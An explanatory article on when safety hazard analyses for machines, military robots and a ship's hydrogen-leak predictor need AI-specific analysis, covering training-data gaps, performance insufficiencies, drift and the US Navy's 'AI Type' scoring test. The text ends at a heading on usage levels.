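# Deciding whether a safety hazard analysis must cover AI functions

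## Hazard analysis and what an AI function changes

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Engineers do it for chemical plants, aircraft, cars, medical devices and factory machines, usually before construction begins, and revisit it when the design changes. Its classic methods took shape when engineers were analysing valves, relays and, later, hand-written programs. Many systems now also include parts that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), most often machine learning, in which a computer sets a program's internal numbers by fitting them to examples. These parts can fail for reasons that the classic methods don't prompt engineers to look for. A safety team therefore has to decide early whether its analysis needs questions about AI.

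### A guard on a machine

One example is a machine with a spinning blade and a guard that stops the blade when a person comes near. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's introduction to the general standard for electronic safety equipment, describes a similar machine in which lifting a hinged cover by 5 mm cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. In the example here, a laser scanner replaces the cover. It measures the distance to the nearest object, and a small program compares the reading with a fixed threshold of 2 metres.

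The blade is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm to people, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a blade that operators approach forty times a shift carries more risk than the same blade behind a door that somebody opens once a month. The safety function is what the guard must do to keep the machine safe against a specific hazardous event, here a hand reaching the moving blade. An engineer might specify that when any object comes within 2 metres, the guard must cut the power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within 1 second. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres in that time, which leaves 40 centimetres to spare. The scanner, program, switch, motor and brake together make up the safety-related system. The IEC standard separately grades how dependable this system has to be, using four "safety integrity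 levels".

Safety engineers divide failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time when a part degrades, such as when the contacts of the guard's relay weld shut. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems* cited a note in IEC 61508 that classes every other failure of a safety-related system as systematic. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing, the procedures or the documents. For example, if a programmer typed 0.2 instead of 2, every guard running that program will always stop the blade too late.

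A functional hazard analysis starts with what the guard does, regardless of how it does it. ASEMS's *Functional Safety Analysis*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, lists conditions to consider for each function in each phase of operation, among them normal performance, degraded performance, absence, inadvertent action and bad timing. Applying these to the guard identifies a blade that keeps turning while an operator clears a jam, a stop that comes half a second late, and a stop when nobody is there, which is harmless unless it annoys operators enough that they disable the scanner.

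Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the machine's parts. The team lists how each part, such as a lens, relay or brake pad, can fail and traces the effect on the machine. ASEMS also describes an extended version, FMECA, which ranks the failures by probability and consequence.

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, the company had concluded that the quality of its existing reviews depended too much on who took part. HAZOP therefore prompts the team with fixed guidewords. In the procedure described in the University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, the team picks a component and a parameter, combines the parameter with a guideword to form a deviation, and looks for causes. For a scanner, combining "distance reading" with "too much" means that it places a person farther away than she is, which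 a shiny steel panel or a wrong calibration might cause.

### The same guard with a trained classifier

A camera and an image classifier could replace the scanner and its 2-metre rule. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label, here "person near" or "clear". Its makers trained it on thousands of labelled photographs, without specifying what a person looks like. The training procedure adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until its output mostly matched the labels on the photographs.

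Much of the analysis stays the same when an AI function is swapped in. The blade is still the hazard, the brake still wears, and a late stop is as dangerous as before. Almost all the new material is in the list of causes.

The first difference is in the specification. A tester can put a dummy 1.9 metres from the scanner, then 2.1, and know what the guard should do each time, but there is no such rule for what counts as a "person". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes training data as taking the place of a written specification and warns, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If the training data has no pictures of kneeling workers, the guard may miss them even though nobody decided it should, so a reviewer has no faulty requirement to find.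 Adding those pictures and retraining may also change how the classifier classifies other people.

Testing is also harder, for a related reason. In an ordinary program, the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem. A rule becomes a comparison in the code, and testers can check a case on each side of it. A classifier's internal numbers don't correspond to features such as kneeling, dusk or overalls, so it is hard to know which pictures are still missing from the test. Running more tests does little to make up for this. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, gives the required rates of dangerous failure as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, depending on the integrity level, and says that testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate them. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with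 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *r* per hour takes about 3/*r* hours of running without a failure. For 10⁻⁷, the middle of that range, this is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The same calculation applies to the laser scanner, but engineers can also use the scanner's design to argue that it is safe, and most of that argument is unavailable for the classifier.

A system can also be hazardous when no part has broken and the program runs as its makers built it. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines a performance insufficiency as a limit in technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour once some condition triggers it. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway. For the guard, the trigger might be a dark coat against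 a dark wall. Under the IEC note, this has to be a systematic failure. ISO accepts that it could be read that way but calls for different measures, because the usual ones assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. Components without AI can have performance insufficiencies too. ISO's examples include the limited range of a sensor, which also applies to the laser scanner. But a classifier has far more such limits, and they are harder to predict.

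Conditions can also change after training. Data drift means that the inputs in use depart from those in training, for example because of new lamps, a replacement camera or winter clothing. Concept drift means that the right answer changes while the inputs stay the same. In the technical report's example, which closely resembles this guard, a model judges how close an operator may safely stand, and then somebody speeds up the machine. The fixed threshold fails here too. If a faster blade takes 2 seconds to stop, a walker covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the 2-metre rule is useless. But the 2-metre rule is written in a document, where the engineer who approves the new blade can find it. The classifier has no such written threshold, because it learned what counts as "near" from labelled photographs.

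All of this assumes offline learning, which ends before the system goes into use. With online learning, the classifier keeps changing during use. Suppose a guard has a "false alarm" button whose presses feed back into training. Operators in a hurry might press it while standing beside the machine, and the guard would gradually stop detecting them. The IET considers online learning that can affect safety to be inconsistent with conventional standards, because any change requires an impact assessment and new verification before the system returns to service.

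### How a good average hides a bad guard

Suppose the makers test the classifier on 100,000 pictures, with these (invented) results:

| Test pictures | Number | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near | 90,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Person near, day lighting | 9,600 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Person near, night lighting | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| All | 100,000 | 90 | 99.91% |

The guard misses one person in five on the night shift, despite an overall accuracy of 99.91%. The loosest requirement in the IET's range for a safety function that acts only on demand is one failure in ten demands, so at night the guard does not qualify for even the lowest level. The same calculation applies if the 400 pictures show people in dark clothing, or people whose skin tone was rare in the training photographs.

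A more accurate classifier can injure more people. Suppose a second classifier raises 200 false alarms on the empty floor, misses the same 10 people by day, and misses only 4 at night. Its 214 errors give it an accuracy of 99.79%. A team choosing by accuracy alone would pick the first classifier, which would injure more people. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a metric compresses information and can obscure safety issues as a result. Its remedy is to start from the hazard analysis and check, for each risk the team has identified, that the test data cover the situations that cause it. In this example, that works only if the team has listed night lighting as a cause.

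### Stretching the old methods

It is disputed whether FMEA and HAZOP can handle these causes. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA is the wrong tool because it was developed for hardware parts with measured failure rates, whereas machine-learning failures are systematic and often emerge only from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf would start from system-level methods. System-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions, is one such method.

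Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, takes the opposite course and adapts HAZOP and FMECA to AI, adding guidewords such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers, a scientist at Britain's workplace safety regulator, agrees that the traditional versions miss AI-specific risks. The paper tries the adapted methods on a driverless factory cart that must avoid people. One HAZOP row lists too little variety in the training data as the cause of poor detection of dark colours. In one FMECA row, novel lighting leads the cart to miss a person. This failure is scored 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 315. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly extends FMEA to causes in data, models, tools, organisations and attacks.

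Khlaaf's objection applies to that score of 5. Nobody has a failure rate for "novel lighting", so the score is a judgement presented as a measurement. The row is still useful because it brings lighting to the attention of people who can test for it. Chambers labels the worksheets conceptual, and they don't compare what teams find with and without the new words. The disagreement matters less for the decision about scope than it might seem, because Khlaaf and Chambers both hold that an unmodified component-by-component analysis will leave out causes that matter.

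### Three questions

A hazard analysis should include AI-specific analysis if the system contains an AI function, that function can affect a hazard, and ordinary analysis would miss causes that matter. An AI function is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from AI technology. The AI-specific analysis covers topics such as training data, performance limits and changed conditions.

Whether the system contains any AI depends on the definition. The Bureau of Indian Standards text counts anything that implements an AI model as AI technology, and defines such a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of almost anything. Read literally, that definition includes the walking-speed calculation behind the 2-metre threshold. The IET uses the British government's narrower definition, which covers machines that do tasks normally needing human intelligence, especially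 when they learn from data. The classifier meets both definitions. It may also be unclear whether a component contains AI at all. For example, the camera may be bought from a supplier who describes it only as a "smart sensor".

An AI function can affect a hazard without being part of any safety function. For example, a scheduling program trained on production records might send workers past a guarded blade fifty times a day instead of ten. If the guard fails once in 1,000 approaches, a dangerous failure would then occur every 20 days on average instead of every 100, even though the guard is unchanged. The IET warns generally that AI may increase the number of demands on a safety system. It gives another route to a hazard, AI-based pattern recognition in a sensor network that feeds a safety component. It says analysts should consider the AI's failures and their effect on hazards "unless it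 can be shown" that under no conditions can the AI affect human safety.

Ordinary analysis may be enough even when the AI function can affect a hazard. If a team fits a single temperature limit to past data and then freezes it, that is machine learning by most definitions, but an engineer can still read the number, question it and test on both sides of it. Ordinary analysis may also be enough if the laser scanner stays in place beside the camera and stops the blade whatever the classifier does. The reasons for the classifier's mistakes then matter much less, provided the scanner really is independent. The absence of AI doesn't prove that ordinary analysis is adequate, however. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) finds established techniques weaker on software behaviour and human interaction, with or without machine learning.

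### Two ways to be wrong

A recorded finding that no AI is present lets the team leave out AI-specific analysis. When the finding is false, the people near the blade bear the risk. Nobody splits the test results by lighting, so the one-in-five miss rate is never recorded. Nobody retests after the new lamps go in, because the file gives no reason to. The mistake also tends to go unnoticed, because the team has skipped the work that would expose it. In the factory-cart study, Chambers says that AI risks often go undetected until a potentially critical incident.

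The opposite error is doing AI-specific work on a system that does not need it, such as searching for training-data bias in a guard that only compares a distance with 2 metres. This is mostly the safer error, but it takes time and expertise. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes conventional hazard analysis as slow, labour-intensive and heavily dependent on experienced specialists, and says that makers of software products with machine learning rarely adopt it. AI-specific work may also require a data scientist. The University of York's *Identifying hazards* assumes diminishing returns as an analysis gets finer, and notes that time and resources limit what analysts find. Searching for bias in a guard that has no training data therefore leaves less time to examine the brake.

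Unnecessary analysis immediately adds to the budget and schedule, and somebody will complain about it. If the team wrongly finds that the analysis can leave out an AI function, the mistake causes no harm on the day they sign the finding and may cause none for years.

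## Delivery robots: the US Navy's scoring test for AI functions

One defence against a false finding is to make the team score every function that could hurt somebody and keep the scores on file. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) proposed such a score for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies Navy weapons as safe, paid for the work. Safety engineers would soon have to review weapons containing machine learning, and they had no guidance on how to do it. The researchers invented a system in which two robots deliver packages, so that they had something to practise on.

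### The robots and their packages

Two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to one person, who is expecting a package from each robot. The robots walk the rest of the way, at first following GPS waypoints from a mission planner that uses machine learning. When they are close to the recipient, a switch transfers control to an image recogniser, which is a convolutional neural network (an image classifier built from layers of filters). It searches colour and infrared images for the recipient's side profile and steers the robot towards it.

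The packages are hazardous, and giving one to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap ("mishap" is the military's word for a harmful event). A robot could easily make this mistake because it may be raining, passers-by may look like the recipient from the side, and most of the training pictures are synthetic, with synthetic backgrounds. The robots must also arrive together. The recipient won't wait for a second package, so a late robot might hand its package to somebody else. The paper uses the vocabulary of guided weapons, such as a "seeker" that takes over for the final approach.

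### How severity and control set the rigour

The team worked within the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, the 2012 standard for system safety across the US military. To assess risk, the standard normally combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware, because nobody can derive the failure rate of a single software function from historical data. This avoids the invented failure rates that Khlaaf criticized in FMEA.

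Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap could, for example, cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. A marginal mishap could injure someone badly enough that they miss work, and a negligible one could cause an injury too minor for that.

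The degree of control is the "software control category", which runs from 1 to 5:

- Autonomous software (1) controls hardware and leaves no chance for anyone or anything else to step in safely.
- Semi-autonomous software (2) leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software (3) issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information can also qualify if it has similar protection.
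- Influential software (4) informs an operator's decisions, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing.
- Software with no safety impact (5) neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information.

Engineers look up severity and control together to get a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
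| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the "level of rigor", the minimum set of analysis and testing tasks. At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks.

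The recogniser steers the robot to a person with nobody checking, so it is in category 1. Because a wrong delivery is also catastrophic, the index is 1. The code analysis is the difficult part. For conventional software, Nagy and Sivapragasam expect it to include modified condition/decision coverage, a test method in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "release the package if the recipient is confirmed and the robot is standing still", three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false.

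A neural network has few decisions of this kind. Its code is mostly loops that multiply and add, and a handful of pictures is enough to run every line. Whether the robot walks to the right person depends on the numbers that training produced, which those tests barely examine. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, because a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. The team concluded that completing the index 1 tasks for an AI function would probably be impossible.

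The robot can still go out on the street if the programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, but the US Department of Defense standard requires the programme to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk, which needs a user representative's agreement. The Navy team's table of interested parties describes the programme manager as "Pressured to meet military requirement; accepts safety risk" and the warfighter as assuming that the system is safe.

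### Lowering the index

The team's preferred remedy is to make the AI function less critical to safety, for example by reducing the severity of the mishap it could cause. Suppose the package stays locked until the recipient enters a code, so that the worst outcome of a wrong delivery is an injury that causes a few lost workdays. The mishap's severity is then marginal, and even fully autonomous software gets index 3.

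The other way is to reduce the software's control. For a catastrophic mishap, moving from category 1 or 2 to category 3 changes the index from 1 to 2, which removes the requirement for code analysis. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, apply this idea to the same robots. Through a screen, the operator can check the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery, take over the steering, or switch from the learned recogniser to a traditional method. Nagy and Miller argue that this human involvement lowers the criticality enough to make code analysis unnecessary.

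This helps only if the operator catches mistakes, because the recogniser makes as many as before. Suppose it picks the wrong person in 1 delivery out of 100. An operator who catches nine in ten of these mistakes reduces wrong deliveries to 1 in 1,000. If months of correct deliveries have made the operator inattentive and half the mistakes get through, the rate is 1 in 200. Nagy and Miller list excessive trust among the ways such systems fail. Category 3 also calls for redundant and independent protection, but an operator who sees only the robot's camera feed can't see what the camera misses. A team that adds a "confirm" button and claims category 3 may have dropped the code analysis without adding the protection needed to justify that.

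### The AI Type test

The scoring test comes after an ordinary functional hazard analysis. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives the steps for that analysis. Engineers list the functions and the ways each can fail, as with the machine guard. They then rate the severity, identify the safety-significant functions, trace those functions to particular software, and assign each piece a criticality index. "Safety-significant" is broader than "safety function" and includes the recogniser, which can cause a mishap even though it doesn't protect anyone.

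Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in this part of the process. A wrong delivery is equally catastrophic whether a neural network or a typing error causes it, so the team can rate severity and control without knowing whether a function contains AI. Only then does the team take each safety-significant function that might contain AI, record which algorithm it will use, and give it up to two points:

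1. One point if developers build the algorithm from data approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, as opposed to an equation that accurately represents real-world physics.
2. One point if they build it from a sample smaller than the whole population of cases.

A function that scores one or two points is an "AI Type" and needs special analysis. For the first criterion, the paper suggests asking whether another developer working under the same conditions could have arrived at different statistics. For the second, it suggests comparing the size of the training set with that of the population. If they are equal, the developer already knows every input and output and could write ordinary code.

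Next, the team asks whether the function needs AI at all, or whether developers could use a traditional algorithm or split the population into smaller groups that ordinary code can handle. If the design calls for a deep neural network, the team asks whether there is enough training data and whether anybody considered an older, simpler method. The team must then justify the function's autonomy by documenting whether a person or conventional equipment could check the function. If neither can, the team documents the function's expected success rate, where its training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data.

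A more detailed subsystem analysis follows, with six questions about corrupted inputs. The first is whether the corruption would call for more training. If a robot's rain sensor stopped sending readings, for example, the team would ask whether the training data include cases with no rain reading, whether the team can find or simulate enough of them, and whether the simulated ones resemble a real sensor failure.

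Checking for safety significance first saves work, since a function such as a neural network that picks the music in the pickup truck doesn't need a score. But a function wrongly placed in category 5 never gets a score either. The mission planner supplies safety-significant information, because its waypoints steer the robots. It is still the function most likely to be put in category 5 by mistake, because it finishes its work before the robots set off and moves no machinery.

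### Scoring the recogniser and the selector

The image recogniser scores 2. It gets one point because its developers train it on synthetic pictures, and another because no collection of pictures covers every variation in coats, streets and rain.

The other function is a naive Bayes selector inside the mission planner. The planner holds several "meta-models", which are tables of statistics that stand in for a full simulation of a trip. The selector looks at 17 attributes of the situation and picks one of five classes of meta-model. To do so, it calculates a score for each class:

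P(class) × P(attribute 1 | class) × … × P(attribute 17 | class)

The first term is how common the class was in training, and each later term is how often that attribute value occurred within the class. The selector picks the class with the highest product. The method is called "naive" because multiplying the terms assumes that the attributes are independent within a class. Suppose the road is wet exactly when it rains, and "rain" and "wet road" each occur in 90% of the training cases for one class and 10% for another. Rain favours the first class by a factor of 9, and the wet road adds no information, but the selector would count both and get a factor of 81, making it far too confident.

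It also scores 2. The training data come from simulations, and the team's 15,000 samples cover only some of the situations the planner could face. A wrong choice could give the two robots poor routes, so that one arrives after the recipient has left.

The two functions get the same score, although the selector is much easier to inspect. If all 17 attributes were yes-or-no values, the selector would consist of about 90 probabilities, which an engineer could read in an afternoon. Allowing each attribute to be missing as well gives 3^17, or about 129 million, possible inputs. A computer could run them all in minutes, although someone would still need a correct answer to check each output against. The team's statement that even small systems are almost impossible to analyse is therefore too strong for a selector like this. A score of 2 doesn't mean twice the danger of a score of 1, because the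 score is used only to decide whether to do the special analysis.

### Three invented cases

The next three functions are not in the paper. They are invented here to try the test on less obvious software.

The first is a calibration for a distance sensor. An engineer places a target at 40 known distances, records the sensor's voltage at each, and fits a straight line. The 40 readings are a sample of all the readings the sensor will ever produce, so the function gets a point. It may get a second, because another engineer with another 40 readings would get a slightly different line. The paper calls a regression line the most basic machine-learning algorithm. Under the test, this calibration therefore needs special analysis.

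The second is a lookup table that determines when the robot should switch from GPS to the recogniser. It has an entry for each of the 64 combinations of eight distance bands, four kinds of weather and two package states. Engineers worked out every entry from the specification. The table covers the whole population and approximates nothing, so it scores 0. It would score 1 if the engineers had filled in the entries by running simulations instead.

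The third is a set of 300 hand-written rules for recognising the recipient, based on interviews with experienced couriers. One rule might reject anybody more than 10 centimetres taller than the person on file. The rules score 0 because they involve no training on data.

| Function | Built from approximations? | Sample smaller than population? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recogniser | Yes | Yes | 2 |
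| Naive Bayes selector | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Calibration from 40 readings | Arguable | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| Complete lookup table | No | No | 0 |
| Hand-written expert rules | No | No | 0 |

### Does the test catch too much or too little?

The test's calibration suggests that it is too broad, and a team that applied it literally would label a large share of ordinary engineering as AI. Most control software contains some constant that an engineer estimated from measurements. For example, the drag coefficient in a flight program comes from a limited number of wind-tunnel runs, so it earns a point under the wording of the second criterion. Few equations represent the physics exactly, too.

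The false alarm wastes little effort if the follow-up is short. Conventional statistics already describe how far to trust the calibration. If individual readings scatter by 2 centimetres, the fitted line is uncertain by about 2/√40, or 0.3 centimetres, in the middle of its range. It is still worth spending a few minutes on one question from the AI-specific list, whether the engineer took all 40 readings in a warm laboratory when the robot will work in cold rain. The paper has no short form of the special analysis for such cases, so a team has to decide for itself when to stop.

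The expert rules suggest that the test misses some functions that count as AI under some definitions. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a set of slides on US Army aviation, counts expert systems as AI. European law's definition depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. Nagy and Miller accept that hand-written knowledge systems are a type of AI but treat them as ordinary computer applications, which existing procedures can certify. For hazard analysis, their position is mostly right, because an engineer can read the 10-centimetre rule, ask what happens when the recipient wears boots, and test it. But 300 rules can have gaps just as training data can, since couriers only know the recipients they have met. Two groups of couriers would also probably write different rules, so the paper's prompt about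 another developer suggests a score of 1, although its formal criterion gives 0.

A more serious omission concerns algorithms that rely on approximations made elsewhere. The mission planner includes a minimax search, which the team lists among the planner's AI technologies. The search chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. It is an exact procedure that involves no learning, so it would score 0 by itself, but here it searches tables of statistics from simulations. Whether it earns a point depends on whether the team scores the algorithm alone or together with its data. Scoring them together is safer, because even an exact search can choose a bad route if the statistics are bad.

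The score is also the same for offline and online learning. The robots keep their arrival times matched using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. This program updates itself in real time, so its behaviour may later differ from what the team tested, but it would get the same 2 points as a recogniser that no longer learns.

### What an invented system can show

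The team invented the robots because a real weapon would have been classified or still under contract, and because an invented system could include as many kinds of AI as the team wanted to study. It based the designs on existing naval research. When the paper came out, the team had finished the design analysis but was still building the software. It also drew on its earlier research into neural networks and game theory.

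That shows a team can carry out the steps in order and fill in the worksheets. It also exposed a conflict between the code analysis and trained models that would arise on any system. It can't show how often the test gives the right answer. The engineers who wrote the test also designed the robots and deliberately included the AI, so nobody had to discover it. On a real programme, the safety engineer may have only a supplier's description. A stronger trial would give several teams the documents for the same existing systems, including some with AI that the documents barely mention, and compare the teams' scores. The teams would probably disagree on cases like the calibration and the courier's rules.

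### The Air Force's "complex functions"

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a two-page airworthiness advisory, uses a different distinction. It contrasts traditional software, which has a finite set of pre-programmed behaviours, with "complex functions", which replace pre-programmed behaviours and outcomes with "adaptive and learning algorithms, with supportive training". Its examples are neural networks, machine learning, artificial intelligence and similar non-deterministic algorithms.

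The recogniser and the selector are complex functions, but the lookup table isn't. The calibration probably isn't either, because once the engineer has fixed the line, the sensor's behaviour is as predictable as any formula's. These classifications match engineering intuition better than the Navy score does. The expert rules should be excluded because they are pre-programmed, but "artificial intelligence" is on the list of examples, so someone who counts expert systems as AI could argue that they are complex functions.

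The reference to non-determinism could mislead a team. A non-deterministic program can give different outputs for the same input. A trained recogniser with frozen parameters will normally give the same answer for the same picture every time, though that answer may be wrong. A supplier could truthfully call it deterministic, and a hurried reviewer might conclude that it is not a complex function. The Navy criteria leave less room for this mistake because they depend on how developers built the function, which freezing the parameters doesn't change.

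The US Air Force advisory also addresses safety-critical functions, but its remedy is less detailed, with no scoring and no list of questions about training data. The Air Force warns that complex functions typically do not meet some of its normal expectations for verifying software. It recommends that programme offices talk to its airworthiness specialists early, since they may need a special architecture and a tailored set of certification criteria.

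### Where the US guidance now stands

Neither test has become part of MIL-STD-882E. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, that an Air Force headquarters wrote in January 2021. According to the draft's cover letter, the existing standard was "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. The draft was to have an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were unfinished.

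The Pentagon then gave the job to a joint working group, chartered in September 2021. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of a non-government one, or replacing parts of it with references to other standards. A limited update, Change 1, came out in September 2023. The additions listed in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) concern harm to civilians, not AI. A separate presentation, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard. If the Pentagon chose to keep the standard, the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in increments. MIL-STD-882E was still in use in 2026, when a US Air Force safety instruction dated 1 May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), cited it.

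Guidance related to the standard has developed faster than the standard itself. Green describes later work by Nagy that sets out fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, from requirements to testing. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outline an introductory Pentagon course that covers a criticality index for AI functions and evidence that developers have completed AI-specific tasks. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) urges programmes to involve testers from the start of development.

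The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to weapons based on their autonomy, not on whether they use machine learning. It can cover a weapon that selects its path by hand-written rules as well as one that uses a neural network. It can't replace a test for AI, because a learned function that only advises an operator may not be autonomous. Engineers can therefore follow MIL-STD-882E, with Change 1, without recording whether any function learned from data, unless their contract or reviewers require it.

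## A hydrogen-leak predictor: usage levels and technology classes in functional safety standards

The Navy team's score depends on how developers built a function. The committees that write functional safety standards for industrial plant also grade an AI function by its effect on the safety function and by how far known methods can assure it. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) applied those grades to a system that predicts how leaked hydrogen will spread inside a ship. They assigned the system usage level D, which adds no requirements specific to AI.

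### A forecast for the control room

The ship takes on compressed hydrogen from a terminal on shore. Leaked gas can build up in the tank connection space, a closed room on board. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, ignites very easily, and burns at any concentration from 4% to 75% in air. When the sensors detect a concentration of 4%, the lower flammability limit, an emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps. Operators in a remote control room can also trigger the shutdown by hand.

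A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so operators would rather deal with a leak earlier, by slowing the transfer, running fans or turning on sprinklers. The sensors show only the current concentration, and a conventional simulation of the gas takes hours. The researchers, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, built a faster predictor that works in two stages.

The first stage estimates the size of the leak. It starts when any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen and runs for 10 seconds. Seven small neural networks each take three successive readings from all 29 sensors, plus 15 summary figures such as the highest concentration and how fast it is rising. Each network outputs a leak rate in grams per second. The system averages the seven outputs and treats a wide spread among them as a warning that the estimate is unreliable. After 10 seconds, it keeps the estimate fixed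 for the rest of the leak.

The second stage is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from measurements made in similar situations. It takes the time, the estimated leak rate and three coordinates, and it predicts the concentration at that place and time, even where there is no sensor. For any one of these five inputs, the similarity between two values x and x′ is

exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

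where training sets ℓ, which determines how quickly similarity fades as the values move apart. There are 31 ways to pick one or more of the five similarities and multiply them together. The team trained a model on all 31 products and kept the 12 that mattered most. The Gaussian process also gives a range around each prediction, which widens where the training data have few similar cases.

No open data exist for leaks in a real tank connection space. The team instead used 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen escaping into an open-ended channel 5.8 metres long, at rates from 0.04 to 1.27 grams a second. Six of the simulations reproduce leaks from the experiments, so the data cover only 26 different leaks.

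The operators would see a map of predicted concentrations with the ranges. While the forecast stays below the flammability limit, they see the trend and carry on as normal. When it approaches the limit, the display recommends measures such as ventilation, but the predictor never operates any equipment. A separate input guard uses hand-written rules to catch missing or stuck sensor readings, and a separate monitor flags readings unlike those in the training data.

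### How far off the forecasts are

In tests, the estimated leak rate was off by 0.052 grams a second on average. When the team gave the Gaussian process the true leak rate, its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen. With the estimated rate, which is all a real ship would have, the average error rose to 2.5 percentage points.

Flehmig and colleagues compare the 1.8 points with the sensors' own accuracy of about 1 point and conclude that the model is nearly as accurate as the measurements allow. For an operator, the 4% flammability limit is the more useful comparison. An underestimate of average size would make a flammable concentration of 5% appear as 2.5%. The average reading in the test data was 10%, and errors near the limit may be smaller, but Flehmig and colleagues don't report those errors separately or say how many seconds of warning an operator would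 get.

The ranges are cautious, since those meant to contain 95% of the measured concentrations contained 99%. The team rejected a version of the model whose narrow ranges often missed the true value, because operators would trust it when it was wrong. But the chosen model's 95% ranges were 12.8 points wide on average, so a range around a forecast near the limit could easily include both safe and flammable concentrations. The ranges also don't account for error in the leak rate, because the Gaussian process treats the networks' estimate as exact.

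That error matters most for large leaks. The training data contain few leaks above 0.8 grams a second, and the networks' estimates are far too low for leaks above 1.0. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that "the system would underestimate hazards when the leak is most severe." They consider the increase in average error acceptable. But the average comes from four test leaks of different sizes, and it could hide a large error on the biggest one, just as the classifier's overall accuracy hid its night-time failures.

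The researchers recommend human supervision for leaks above 1.0 grams a second, where the model is extrapolating. But if the networks estimate a leak of 1.2 grams a second as 0.6, it will appear to need no special supervision. The monitor might detect unusual sensor readings, or the seven networks might give conflicting estimates. The researchers list the guard and the monitor among the parts that still need concrete implementation, so nobody yet knows how often they would catch such a leak.

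Another limit is that the forecast fixes the leak rate after 10 seconds and doesn't use the sensors after that. If a seal leaks 0.2 grams a second at first and tears open a minute later, the map will still show the spread at the original rate. An attentive operator could notice the live readings rising above the forecast. The test results can't reveal this problem because the method assumes a roughly constant leak rate.

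None of these limits involves a broken part, so they are performance insufficiencies. In the scheme the researchers used, the level they assign determines whether a hazard analysis has to cover such insufficiencies.

### The usage levels and technology classes

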